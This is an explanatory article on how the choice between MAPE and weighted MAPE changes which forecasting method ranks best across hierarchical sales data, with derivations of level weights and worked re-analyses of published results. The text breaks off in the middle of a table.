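# MAPE and weighted MAPE: how the error measure decides which forecasting method ranks best across a hierarchy

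## Forecasts at several levels and the two error measures

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the weighted mean absolute percentage error (WMAPE) both summarise many forecast errors as a single percentage. MAPE is the average of the absolute percentage errors of the individual forecasts. WMAPE is the sum of the absolute errors, in units, divided by the sum of the actual values. Organisations use such measures to choose between forecasting methods. Tofallis reports in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that surveys show MAPE to be the most widely used accuracy measure in businesses.

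MAPE and weighted MAPE give identical results when all actual values are the same size, but they can differ when the sizes vary. A company's sales figures vary widely in size, because the same evaluation may include forecasts for one slow product in one shop and for the whole business.

### Hierarchies and the people who use them

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales of one brand of coffee. A hierarchy is a set of time series in which the series at one level add up to those at the level above. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, give a small one with seven series. Four of them, AA, AB, BA and BB, form the bottom level, which is the most detailed. The rest are sums:

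$$A = AA + AB, \qquad B = BA + BB, \qquad Z = A + B$$

Z is the grand total, or top level. For example, Z could be a retailer's total sales, A and B the sales of its two shops, and the bottom series the sales of two products in each shop. All three levels are complete, meaning that the series at each level add up to the grand total. If the retailer had three shops but kept subtotals for only two, the shop level would be incomplete.

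Real hierarchies are much larger and seldom form a single tree. Products belong to brands and categories, shops belong to regions, and someone will want the sales of one brand in one region, which combines the two groupings. The M5 data set, which contains retail sales used in a well-known forecasting competition, has 42,840 series across all levels, according to *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on open-source forecasting software. About 30,000 of those are at the bottom level.

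Different decisions need forecasts at different levels. According to Zambon and colleagues, a retailer plans replenishment for each product in each shop, capacity for each shop, and strategy for a category or a country. The textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* adds the distribution centre, which has to find staff for everything it handles, the brand manager, whose campaigns affect every product in the brand, and the finance department, which reports revenue by division or for the company. Outside retail, Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024), in *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, describe a delivery platform that divides London into 117 delivery areas, 18 zones and one market. Planning for each delivery area determines what couriers earn, so errors at that level directly affect their pay.

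The levels also differ in how hard they are to forecast. A single product in a single shop may sell nothing on most days, with an occasional spike. Adding many such series together cancels much of the noise, which makes the upper series smoother and more predictable. A single accuracy figure for the whole hierarchy therefore combines errors from series that differ in size and difficulty and matter to different people.

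### Making the forecasts add up

Forecasts generally do not add up across levels the way past sales do. If a planner fits one model to each product and another to the total, the product forecasts will almost certainly not sum to the total forecast. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) points out that even a centralised forecasting team may use different data, methods or objectives for different series.

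Forecasts are coherent if they add up across levels exactly as the data do. *Forecast Reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2025) describes coherence as desirable. If the forecast for a state differs from the sum of the forecasts for its stores, inventory planners and revenue planners are working from conflicting forecasts, however accurate each one is on its own.

The simplest way to make forecasts coherent is bottom-up forecasting, in which the forecaster predicts only the bottom-level series and sums those forecasts to get every level above. One badly wrong product forecast then has little effect on the total. But the method relies on the noisiest series in the hierarchy, and a seasonal pattern that is obvious in the total may be too faint to detect in any one product. In top-down forecasting, the forecaster predicts the total and splits it among the lower series by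 proportions, often their historical shares. This often gives an accurate total but less accurate product forecasts, and any error in the total carries into every forecast below it.

Reconciliation starts with separate forecasts for the series at every level and adjusts them to make them coherent. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), which presents a reconciliation toolbox for the programming language R, explains that the regression-based versions are attractive because they use information from all levels, whereas bottom-up and top-down methods each rely on one.

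### From single errors to one number

Write $A_i$ for an actual value and $F_i$ for its forecast, with $i$ running over the $n$ forecasts in the evaluation. The absolute error is $|A_i - F_i|$, the size of the miss regardless of direction. Two common summaries work directly with it, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i - F_i| \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i - F_i)^2}$$

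Squaring makes RMSE more sensitive than MAE to large misses. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example with ten months of demand alternating between 10 and 12 and a constant forecast of 11. Every miss is one unit, so MAE and RMSE are both 1. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20, MAE rises to 1.8 and RMSE to 3.

Both summaries are in the units of the series, and that limits what they can say. An MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and dismal for one that sells 30. MAPE removes the units by dividing each error by its own actual value before averaging:

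$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i - F_i|}{A_i}$$

WMAPE also removes the units, but it divides only once, at the end:

$$\text{WMAPE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i - F_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i}$$

It may not be obvious why the second formula deserves the name of a weighted MAPE, since no weights appear in it. They have cancelled. Take the percentage errors from the MAPE formula and give each one a weight equal to its actual value, so that a product selling 100 counts ten times as much as a product selling 10. The weighted average is then

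$$\frac{\sum_{i} A_i \cdot \dfrac{|A_i - F_i|}{A_i}}{\sum_{i} A_i} = \frac{\sum_{i}|A_i - F_i|}{\sum_{i}A_i}$$

and the right-hand side is total error over total volume. The cancelling step needs every actual to be above zero. The ratio itself needs only a total above zero, so WMAPE survives a day without sales and MAPE does not.

MAPE averages the absolute errors after weighting each by $1/A_i$, so a miss of one unit adds ten times as much to MAPE when the actual is 10 as when it is 100. In WMAPE, a miss of one unit adds the same amount whatever the size of the actual.

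Dividing the top and bottom of WMAPE by $n$ turns it into MAE divided by the mean actual value. Two methods tested on the same data share that mean, so WMAPE always ranks them in the same order as MAE. *Error measures* warns that MAE, applied across products of different size, lets the fast sellers dominate although a slow seller may be equally important. The chapter later describes the extra weight that WMAPE puts on large actuals as intuitively sensible. The two remarks are compatible if all the forecasts are for one product over time. They conflict across a range of products, and someone has to decide whether the fast sellers should dominate.

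### Where the ratio comes from and what people call it

Businesses usually call the ratio WMAPE or WAPE (weighted absolute percentage error). Older papers call it MAD/Mean, where MAD stands for mean absolute deviation, another term for MAE. Rombouts and colleagues trace the ratio to Hoover, whose article *Measuring Forecast Accuracy* (2006) dealt with omissions in the forecasting software of the time.

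A year later, Kolassa and Schütz (2007) made a fuller early case for the MAD/Mean ratio in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*. People had proposed the ratio as a substitute for MAPE on series with many zeros. Kolassa and Schütz explained that it is a weighted mean of percentage errors, and they listed advantages that included its use in inventory decisions and a lack of bias when choosing between methods. That last advantage has limits, since *Error measures* shows that WMAPE can favour a forecast of zero for a product that rarely sells. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) report a different objection from Hyndman, that dividing by the mean assumes a stable mean, which sales with a trend or seasonality do not have.

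The measure has since spread beyond inventory control. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses it to compare accuracy between levels of a car maker's hierarchy, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies it to epidemic forecasts. It is also available as a ready-made software function. Lightning AI's documentation page *Weighted MAPE* has the same formula but wrongly gives the range of results as 0 to 1. The ratio can exceed 1, since a forecast of 30 against an actual of 10 gives 2, or 200%.

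WMAPE can also refer to different calculations. Some analysts compute one WMAPE for each series and average the results. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, cautions that this average is a different statistic from the pooled WMAPE, which is a single ratio over all the series together.

### Two products and a total

The two measures can rank forecasting methods differently even in a very small hierarchy. Product A sells 100 units and product B sells 10, for a total of 110. Method P forecasts 90 for A and 10 for B, for a total of 100. Method Q forecasts 100 for A and 5 for B, for a total of 105. Both sets of forecasts are coherent.

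| Series | Actual | P: forecast | P: error | P: % error | Q: forecast | Q: error | Q: % error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10.0% | 100 | 0 | 0.0% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.0% | 5 | 5 | 50.0% |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 105 | 5 | 4.5% |

MAPE is the plain average of the three percentages for each method:

$$\text{P: } \frac{10.0 + 0.0 + 9.1}{3} \approx 6.4\% \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } \frac{0.0 + 50.0 + 4.5}{3} \approx 18.2\%$$

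For the pooled WMAPE, the actuals add up to 100 + 10 + 110 = 220, and the errors to 20 units for P and 10 for Q:

$$\text{P: } \frac{20}{220} \approx 9.1\% \qquad\qquad \text{Q: } \frac{10}{220} \approx 4.5\%$$

P's MAPE is lower than Q's by a factor of almost three, but its WMAPE is higher by a factor of two. This ranking reversal is due only to the error measure, since the forecasts and the data are the same.

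The cause is B's small size. Q misses B by five units, half of P's miss on A, but those five units are half of B's sales. This 50% error accounts for nearly all of Q's MAPE. WMAPE weights B's percentage error by only 10/220, so the same error adds little more than two points.

Suppose B had sold 40 units and every forecast had missed by the same number of units as before. Q's error on B would then be 12.5%, and Q would rank better on MAPE as well, with 5.4% against P's 5.7%. The two methods have equal MAPEs when B sells about 37 units. Q has the lower pooled WMAPE however much B sells, because its total error stays at half of P's.

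Both answers are valid. P's forecasts are much more useful for ordering stock of B, since Q's would have left the shelf half empty, but Q's are more useful for planning warehouse space for both products.

Changing the error measure does not always reverse the ranking of methods, and *Forecasting hierarchies* includes a case where it nearly does. The chapter simulates three products, one with a trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with neither, and forecasts a final year in three ways. Each cell below gives the MAE, with the MAPE in brackets.

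| Series | Bottom-up | Top-down | Reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 178 (9.5%) | 203 (10.2%) | 130 (7.0%) |
| Product B | 65 (3.3%) | 150 (8.0%) | 43 (2.2%) |
| Product C | 122 (6.4%) | 168 (8.9%) | 104 (5.3%) |
| Total | 340 (5.9%) | 206 (3.5%) | 220 (3.8%) |

Top-down is the least accurate of the three methods on every product but the most accurate on the total. Reconciliation ranks first overall on both measures and bottom-up ranks second, but bottom-up's lead over top-down depends on the measure. The average of the four MAPEs is about 6.3% for bottom-up and 7.7% for top-down, a gap of more than a fifth. The sum of the four MAEs, which ranks the methods in the same order as the pooled WMAPE, is 705 for bottom-up and 727 for top-down, a gap of about 3%. If top-down's average error on the total had been 23 units smaller, with nothing else changed, it would have beaten bottom-up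 on WMAPE but remained well behind on MAPE.

This example has only three products beneath the total, all of broadly similar size. A retailer's hierarchy has thousands of series at the bottom, many of them tiny, but still only a few at the top. What does each measure count in such a hierarchy, and when does the difference change which method ranks best?

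## How each measure divides its weight among the levels

MAPE and the pooled WMAPE are both weighted averages of the errors on the separate levels, but they use different weights. A level weight is the fraction of a measure's total weight that falls on one level of the hierarchy. In MAPE, it is proportional to the number of series on the level, so the bottom level gets nearly all the weight. In the pooled WMAPE, it is proportional to the level's volume. Every complete level has the same volume, so these levels get equal weight.

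### Deriving the level weights

Suppose a hierarchy has $n$ series on $L$ levels, with $n_l$ series on level $l$, and that the evaluation covers one period. Sorting the terms of MAPE by level gives

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}\sum_{i \in l}\frac{|A_i - F_i|}{A_i} = \sum_{l}\frac{n_l}{n}\,\text{MAPE}_l$$

where $\text{MAPE}_l$ is the plain average of the percentage errors on level $l$. The top level has one series, so its weight is $1/n$.

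For the pooled WMAPE, write $V_l$ for the sum of the actual values on level $l$. The level WMAPE is the level's total absolute error divided by $V_l$, which means that the total absolute error is $V_l$ times the level WMAPE. Adding up the levels gives

$$\text{pooled WMAPE} = \frac{\sum_{l} V_l\,\text{WMAPE}_l}{\sum_{l} V_l}$$

If every level is complete, each $V_l$ equals the grand total. The totals cancel and leave

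$$\text{pooled WMAPE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l}\text{WMAPE}_l$$

The top series now has a weight of $1/L$. Any other series has a weight of $1/L$ times its share of the grand total. Both formulas also hold over many periods if every series has a forecast for each period.

The hierarchy in *Automobile demand forecasting* shows roughly how large the difference is. It has 4,937 series on five levels, from all orders for one car brand down to orders for one type of car in one national market.

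| Level | Series | Level weight in MAPE | Level weight in pooled WMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | 1 | 0.02% | 20% |
| Market | 23 | 0.5% | 20% |
| Market and product cluster | 115 | 2.3% | 20% |
| Market and product line | 412 | 8.3% | 20% |
| Market and product type | 4,386 | 88.8% | 20% |

The weight on the brand total is almost a thousand times larger in the pooled WMAPE than in MAPE.

The levels need not form a single tree. In *Phorecaster 365*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) tested their forecasting system on invented sales of six medicines in five regions. The 30 bottom series can be summed into six product totals, five region totals and one portfolio total. Neither the product totals nor the region totals subdivide the other, but each set adds up to the portfolio total, so all four levels are complete. The portfolio's weight is 1/42 in MAPE and 1/4 in the pooled WMAPE.

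Time can add levels too. In the London delivery data of Rombouts and colleagues, areas, zones and the whole market each have half-hourly, hourly and daily series. Each of these nine combinations covers all the deliveries, so a WMAPE pooled over everything would give each one 11.1% of the weight. A working day has 34 half-hours and 17 hours, which makes 52 forecasts for each of the 136 places, or 7,072 in total. MAPE is undefined for half-hours without deliveries. Leaving those aside, it would put 56% of its weight on the half-hourly forecasts for single areas and 0.014% on the daily forecast for the whole market.

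The pooled WMAPE gives every level equal weight, so it depends on how many levels an organisation keeps. If a retailer with product, shop and total levels adds a regional level, the weight of the product level falls from 33% to 25%, although no forecast has changed. MAPE would barely change, because the few regional series would be averaged with thousands of product series.

### When the level totals differ

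The levels have equal weights only when their totals are equal, so an incomplete level, which has a smaller total, gets a smaller weight. To test forecasting methods on imperfect data, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *CoRe*, deleted a random 20% of the bottom-level series from hierarchies in which everything had added up. Two of these hierarchies, one of road traffic and one of employment, have four levels. If the deleted series carried 20% of the volume, the bottom level's weight in a pooled WMAPE would fall from 25% to 21%, and the weight of each other level would rise to 26%.

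A level can also be incomplete by accident, as when a data feed fails. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend holding back the affected series and going ahead with the rest, and they require disclosure of what is missing from any portfolio total. If the evaluation drops the failed series from the bottom level but still counts it in the total, the bottom level loses weight.

Negative values cause a different problem. Suppose one product sells 100 units, and another has more returns than sales and ends the month at −20. The total and the sum of the bottom-level values are both 80, so the two levels keep their equal weights. But within the bottom level, the first product has a weight of 125% and the second a weight of −25%, so WMAPE is no longer a useful average of percentage errors. Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Automobile demand forecasting*, put absolute values in the denominator.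 The bottom level then has a volume of 120 against 80 for the total, and the level weights become 60% and 40%.

The levels also lose their equal weights if the upper series are averages instead of sums. *Hierarchically Regularized Deep Forecasting* (Paria, Sen and colleagues, 2021) divides each upper series by the number of bottom series beneath it, because neural networks train better on values of similar size. A total over ten series is then no larger than one typical series, and a pooled WMAPE would give it about one eleventh of the weight, as MAPE does. The paper avoids this by computing WMAPE for each level and taking the plain mean across levels, which gives each level a weight of $1/L$ whatever its total.

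### Ten equal series and their total

A hierarchy with ten bottom series of equal size isolates the effect of the level weights. Each series has an actual value of 10, so the total is 100. Method R forecasts 8 for every series, 2 too low, and therefore 80 for the total. Method S's forecasts for the series are alternately 3 too high and 3 too low, so its errors cancel and its forecast for the total is exactly right.

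| | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each bottom series | 20% | 30% |
| Error on the total | 20% | 0% |
| MAPE | 20% | 27.3% |
| Pooled WMAPE | 20% | 15% |

MAPE averages eleven percentages, ten from the bottom level and one from the top, so S scores 300/11, or 27.3%. The pooled WMAPE gives each level half the weight, so S scores 15%. R has a 20% error everywhere, so it scores 20% under any weighting.

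S ranks ahead of R when the total has more than a third of the weight. The total has one eleventh of the weight in MAPE, which puts R ahead, and half in the pooled WMAPE, which puts S ahead. With only two bottom series, the total would have exactly a third of the weight in MAPE, and the two methods would tie.

If the ten series are split, in order, into two groups of five, the group totals form a middle level. Within each group, S's errors cancel except for 3 units, which is 6% of the group's total of 50. S's pooled WMAPE falls to 12%, the average of 30%, 6% and 0% at the three levels. Its MAPE also falls, to 24%, but remains above R's 20%.

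### Weights between levels and within a level

The reversal between R and S resembles the one between P and Q, the two methods from the earlier example with products that sold 100 and 10 units, but it has a different cause. MAPE and the pooled WMAPE differ in how they divide weight between levels and among the series within a level. Within a level, MAPE weights all series equally, while WMAPE weights them by volume.

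An intermediate measure separates the two effects. It uses the level WMAPEs, which weight series by volume within each level, but combines them with MAPE's level weights, $n_l/n$. The difference between the two measures then splits into two parts:

$$\text{MAPE} - \text{WMAPE} = \underbrace{\sum_{l}\frac{n_l}{n}\left(\text{MAPE}_l - \text{WMAPE}_l\right)}_{\text{within levels}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l}\left(\frac{n_l}{n} - \frac{1}{L}\right)\text{WMAPE}_l}_{\text{between levels}}$$

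| Method | MAPE | Intermediate measure | Pooled WMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Q | 18.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| R | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| S | 27.3% | 27.3% | 15.0% |

For P and Q, the whole change happens in the step from MAPE to the intermediate measure, so the hierarchy doesn't contribute to the reversal. The bottom series for R and S are all the same size, and the whole change there comes from the level weights.

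Because of this distinction, reporting each level separately settles the disagreement between the measures for R and S but not for P and Q. Both measures rank R first at the bottom level and S first at the top, so the only remaining question is how much each level matters. For P and Q, the measures disagree even on the bottom level alone, where P has a MAPE of 5% against Q's 25% but a WMAPE of 9.1% against Q's 4.5%. Real hierarchies have thousands of bottom series of very unequal size, and both effects occur at once.

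### Why the bottom still contributes most of the error

The bottom level usually contributes more to the pooled WMAPE than any other level, because its errors are larger. WMAPE still gives the high levels more weight than MAPE does.

For coherent forecasts this follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. If the forecasts and the data both add up, the error on a shop's total is the sum of the errors on its products:

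$$\left|\sum_{i}(A_i - F_i)\right| \le \sum_{i}|A_i - F_i|$$

The two sides are equal only if no product's error offsets another's, as with method R. Summed over all shops, the absolute error at the shop level therefore cannot exceed that at the product level. Both levels have the same total volume, so the shop level's WMAPE cannot be higher than the product level's. The same argument applies to each step up the hierarchy. WMAPE therefore never decreases from one level to the level below it, and the bottom level contributes at least $1/L$ of the pooled WMAPE.

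The argument applies only when one level subdivides the other. It does not show whether Kazemzadeh and Naderi's product totals or their region totals have the lower WMAPE, although the bottom level cannot have a lower WMAPE than either. The argument also does not hold for MAPE. P's forecasts are coherent, but their MAPE is 5% on the two products and 9.1% on the total, because P's only error is on the large product.

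The ranking depends on how much the methods' errors differ on each level, not just on how much each level contributes to the error. Paria and colleagues compared their neural network method, HiReD, with seven others on four levels of the M5 retail data. HiReD has the lowest mean WMAPE, 0.113, compared with 0.117 for L2Emb. It also has the lowest error on each of the three upper levels, but at the bottom it ranks fourth with 0.279, while L2Emb ranks first with 0.269. The bottom level supplies more than half of both methods' error, yet HiReD still ranks ahead of L2Emb because its small advantages on the upper levels total 0.024, more than its deficit of 0.010 at the bottom. If the bottom level had more than about 44% of the weight, with the rest shared equally, L2Emb would rank ahead of HiReD. Weights based on the number of series would put far more than that on the bottom of a retail hierarchy.

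The traffic data with deleted series showed the opposite. Cristian and colleagues report that their method, CoRe, has the lowest WMAPE of four methods on all three upper levels. On the bottom level its WMAPE is 19.2, or 1,916%, against 15.5 for a method that forces the forecasts to be coherent. They do not combine the levels into one WMAPE, but a plain mean over the four levels would be about 5.0 for CoRe and 4.2 for the coherent method, so the bottom level would decide the result. Numbers this strange are weak evidence about the methods, since a forecast of zero for every series would have a WMAPE of only 1, or 100%. But they do illustrate that one level with enormous errors can decide the ranking even when all levels have equal weight.

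### A test on an online retailer's sales

Huard, Garnier and Stoltz (2020), in *Hierarchical robust aggregation of sales forecasts at aggregated levels in e-commerce*, published results detailed enough to check the formula for the pooled WMAPE. They forecast weekly sales, in euros, for the French online retailer Cdiscount. Its 620,749 products are grouped into 3,004 narrow categories called subsubfamilies, which form 570 subfamilies and 53 families. With the total, that makes 3,628 series. These don't include individual products, so the subsubfamilies are the bottom level here.

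Huard and colleagues call their error measure MAPE, but the formula is a version of WMAPE. They explain that the usual MAPE does not work on their data, where 45% of the weekly sales figures for subsubfamilies are zero. Instead, they divide the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the sales for each week, then average the results over the 52 weeks of 2017. Every level has the same total sales in any week, so the levels should still have equal weights.

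The data support the assumption that all levels have equal total sales. Multiplying each level's average weekly sales per series by its number of series gives 30.3, 30.4, 30.5 and 30.5 million euros, from bottom to top.

Huard and colleagues built 73 simple predictors, most of them versions of exponential smoothing, a standard technique that gives recent sales more influence than older ones. Their method combines the 73 predictions for each series and updates their weights every week according to past accuracy. The table compares this combined forecast with the single predictor that turned out to be best over the test year. The forecasts are for six weeks ahead.

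| Level | Series | Combined forecast | Best single predictor in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 11.71% | 11.34% |
| Families | 53 | 18.32% | 16.96% |
| Subfamilies | 570 | 22.20% | 22.11% |
| Subsubfamilies | 3,004 | 32.09% | 36.00% |
| Plain average of the four levels | | 21.08% | 21.60% |
| Reported for the whole hierarchy | 3,628 | 21.08% | 21.74% |

The average of the combined forecast's four level errors matches the reported figure to the second decimal. The same is true of two other methods in the paper. The average and the reported figure are both 22.15% for the method that picks a predictor for each series by its accuracy on earlier data, and both 17.67% for the method that picks the best predictor for each series in hindsight.

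The single predictor is the exception, with an average of 21.60% and a reported figure of 21.74%. The figures differ because Huard and colleagues chose the best of the 73 predictors separately for each row, so the entries for families and subsubfamilies may come from different predictors. For the whole hierarchy, they had to use the same predictor on every level, so its error could only be the same as or higher than the average.

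The combined forecast therefore loses to the rival on the three upper levels but still wins overall on WMAPE, because its advantage at the bottom level is 3.91 percentage points and its deficits on the upper levels add up to only 1.82.

Each row compares the combined forecast with a different predictor, so some of those three losses might vanish against a fixed one. The predictor chosen for the whole hierarchy allows a partial check. Its errors on the four levels add up to four times 21.74, or about 87.0, and the four level winners' errors add up to 86.4. Its error on each level is at least as high as the winner's, so it is at most about 0.6 points worse on any one level. Its error on families is therefore no more than about 17.6%, which is still lower than the combined forecast's 18.32%. Its error on subsubfamilies, the bottom level, is at least 36%. So even against this one predictor, the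 combined forecast is worse on families and much better on subsubfamilies. On the other two levels, the margins are too small to tell which is better.

The bottom level accounts for 38% of the combined forecast's error and the total for 14%. The level errors increase from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. The triangle inequality did not guarantee this, because the forecasts had not been reconciled.

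Huard and colleagues summarise their results as a global MAPE of about 20%. Taken literally, that term means that every series counts equally, which would give the subsubfamilies 83% of the weight. Applying such weights to the level errors in the table gives 30.3% for the combined forecast and 33.5% for the rival chosen level by level, a gap of more than 3 points instead of half a point. A true MAPE would also change the weights within each level, but the published figures do not show by how much. Huard and colleagues consider the subsubfamilies the most important level because the forecasts there drive decisions about products, but their overall figure gives that level a quarter of the weight.

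### Different calculations under one name

The weekly averaging at Cdiscount is one of several calculations called WMAPE or WAPE. They differ in when the analyst divides.

| Calculation | Series count | Periods count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ratio over all series and periods | By volume | By volume | Cristian and colleagues, for each level |
| One ratio per series, then the average | Equally | By volume within the series | Rombouts and colleagues; *Automobile demand forecasting* |
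| One ratio per period, then the average | By volume within the period | Equally | Huard and colleagues |

Computing a ratio for each series and then averaging the ratios gives every series equal weight, as MAPE does. If the test covers a single period, the result equals MAPE. The top series again has a weight of $1/n$ if the average covers the whole hierarchy, and within a level the small series count as much as the large ones.

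For the London deliveries, Rombouts and colleagues compute the ratio for each of the 117 areas and take the plain average, so every area within that level has equal weight. Westminster has about 5% of the volume of Romford, the busiest area, so one misjudged delivery in Westminster raises the average about twenty times as much as one in Romford. Rombouts and colleagues say that they like the measure partly because it emphasises larger demand and so gives priority to busy periods. It does so within each area, but it does not give priority to busy areas.

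The car maker's study also uses a formula that doesn't fully match its purpose. *Automobile demand forecasting* leaves revenue out of its weights on the grounds that production planning depends on accuracy in volume. But it calculates WMAPE separately for each series over the forecast horizon and then averages the results across the series on a level, so a type of car that sells two a month in a small market counts as much as one that sells hundreds in a large market. To measure how many cars the forecasts get wrong relative to the number ordered, the study would have to add up the errors and the orders across all the series before dividing.

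Computing a ratio for each period and then averaging changes how much each period counts, but not the level weights, since the level totals are equal within every period. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in one week with errors of 50, and 900 units in the next with errors of 90. The weekly ratios are 50% and 10%, and their average is 30%. The pooled ratio is 140/1,000, or 14%. Cdiscount's busiest week had about 2.9 times the sales of an average week, so an error of the same size in euros counted about a third as much in that week as in an average one. Accurate forecasts for Black Friday therefore improve a method's score less under the weekly average than under the pooled ratio.

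Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting both the equal average across series and the pooled ratio, because the average describes a typical series and the ratio describes total error relative to total volume.

The unit of measurement also affects the weights. If $p_i$ is the price or cost of one unit, the weighted version is

$$\frac{\sum_{i} p_i\,|A_i - F_i|}{\sum_{i} p_i A_i}$$

for the individual products, and the upper levels are sums of money instead of sums of units. Revenue adds up just as units do, so each complete level still has a weight of $1/L$. Within a level, the weights can change completely. If a shop sells 10 phones at €500 and 100 cables at €5, the cables have 91% of the weight in units and the phones have 91% of the weight in euros.

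Measuring sales in money instead of units also changes which errors cancel when products are added together. A forecast with one phone too few and one cable too many is exactly right for the shop's total in units, but €495 too low for its total revenue. A method can therefore look better on the total in units than in revenue, or the reverse, even if its product forecasts are the same.

Counting units still involves a choice of weights. Medicines come in different pack sizes and strengths, and Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that adding them into one total is a commercial convention. A pack of 100 tablets has the same weight as a pack of 10 if a company counts packs, but ten times the weight if it counts tablets.

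## A published comparison in which the winner changes

*SLOTH* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 forecasting methods on three hierarchies and reports both MAPE and weighted MAPE for each. On one hierarchy, the method with the lowest MAPE ranks fourth on weighted MAPE. The paper also gives the errors of 11 methods at each level, which is enough to recompute both totals and find where the ranking changes.

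SLOTH, a 2023 neural network from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, is no longer the state of the art. *GMP-AR* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same group's next method had lower errors than SLOTH on all three data sets. *Chronos-2* (2026) presents a newer general-purpose model and tests it on the tourism data that SLOTH used. The 2023 results are included here because they show how the choice of error measure can change which method ranks best.

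### Three hierarchies and twenty methods

The Tourism data are quarterly tourist flows in Australia from 1998 to 2006. Labour is monthly Australian employment from 1978 to 2020, and M5 is part of the daily Walmart sales data from the M5 competition, covering 2011 to 2016. The methods forecast eight periods ahead for each dataset.

| Data set | Series per level, from the top | All series | Bottom level's weight in MAPE | Bottom level's weight in pooled WMAPE |
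|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | 1, 4, 28, 56 | 89 | 63% | 25% |
| Labour | 1, 8, 16, 32 | 57 | 56% | 25% |
| M5 | 1, 3, 10, 30, 70 | 114 | 61% | 20% |

The paper's text gives Labour 57 bottom series and 49 above them, but its table lists 57 series in all, 32 of them at the bottom. The table is right, and *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) lists the same numbers.

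The text is also misleading about M5. It describes a hierarchy that goes down to individual products, but 70 series are far too few for that. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) lists 3,049 products in 10 stores. The only levels it lists that fit SLOTH's numbers are the total, states, stores, product categories within each store and departments within each store. Each bottom series is therefore a whole department, with more than 400 products on average. Departments that large seldom have sales near zero, so the trouble that percentage errors have there has little to do with the reversal on M5.

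SLOTH starts by running the history of each series through a recurrent network, a type that reads a sequence step by step. It then passes information between the levels in both directions. The lower series receive features of the series above them, whose trends and seasons are clearer, and the upper series receive features from below, which help them to follow sudden changes. The network forecasts every series from the combined features. Since these forecasts do not add up, a final step has to make them coherent, and Zhou and colleagues tried three versions of it:

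- SLOTH(Opt) looks for the closest set of coherent forecasts that also respects limits, such as no negative sales. This is the version they propose, and it can take costs into account as well, which they tried in a separate scheduling experiment.
- SLOTH(Proj) looks for the closest coherent set without any limits.
- SLOTH(BU) is the bottom-up version.

The other 17 entries are five statistical methods and six other neural networks, each entered in a projected and a bottom-up version. Four of the statistical methods use ARIMA, a standard model that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors.

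The neural network results are averages over five independent runs, with the spread in brackets. The paper calls the spread a variance, but it must be something like a standard deviation. One entry has an average error of 0.0228 and a spread of 0.0072, but the variance of five non-negative errors with that average cannot exceed 0.0026.

### Six methods trade places on M5

The same six methods occupy the first six places on both measures, but the top three and the next three change places.

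| Method | MAPE | Rank | Weighted MAPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOTH(Opt) | 11.16% | 1 | 6.96% | 4 |
| SLOTH(Proj) | 11.21% | 2 | 7.04% | 6 |
| SLOTH(BU) | 11.27% | 3 | 7.03% | 5 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 11.34% | 4 | 6.38% | 1 |
| ARIMA, MinT reconciliation | 11.40% | 5 | 6.75% | 2 |
| DeepAR, bottom-up | 11.51% | 6 | 6.86% | 3 |

MinT adjusts the forecasts based on the pattern of their past errors, and DeepAR is an established neural network. Zhou and colleagues write that SLOTH comes third on weighted MAPE, but it is fourth in their table. They also write that statistical methods do poorly against neural networks, but on M5, bottom-up ARIMA beats all 12 entries from rival networks on both measures and also beats SLOTH on weighted MAPE.

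SLOTH(Opt)'s lead on MAPE is much less certain than its deficit on weighted MAPE. The lead is 0.18 percentage points, exactly the reported spread between runs. If that spread is a standard deviation and the runs are normally distributed, about one run in six would score worse than ARIMA. The average of five runs has a smaller uncertainty, about 0.08 points, so the lead is probably not just luck in training. The deficit on weighted MAPE is 0.58 points, more than three times the spread of 0.17. These spreads measure only how much results vary when the network is retrained, so they don't show how the two methods would compare on other dates.

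There is fairly good evidence that ARIMA wins on weighted MAPE, but weaker evidence that SLOTH wins on MAPE. A cautious reader could call MAPE a tie. Even then, the choice of measure decides whether SLOTH looks as good as ARIMA or clearly worse.

### Rebuilding the two totals

The table below gives the errors of SLOTH(Opt) and bottom-up ARIMA at each level of M5, in percent. The paper prints the weighted figures divided by five, the number of levels, so that they add up to the total. Multiplying them by five gives the WMAPE for each level, with a rounding uncertainty of about 0.03 points.

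| Level | Series | SLOTH, MAPE | ARIMA, MAPE | SLOTH, WMAPE | ARIMA, WMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 3.23 | 2.59 | 3.25 | 2.55 |
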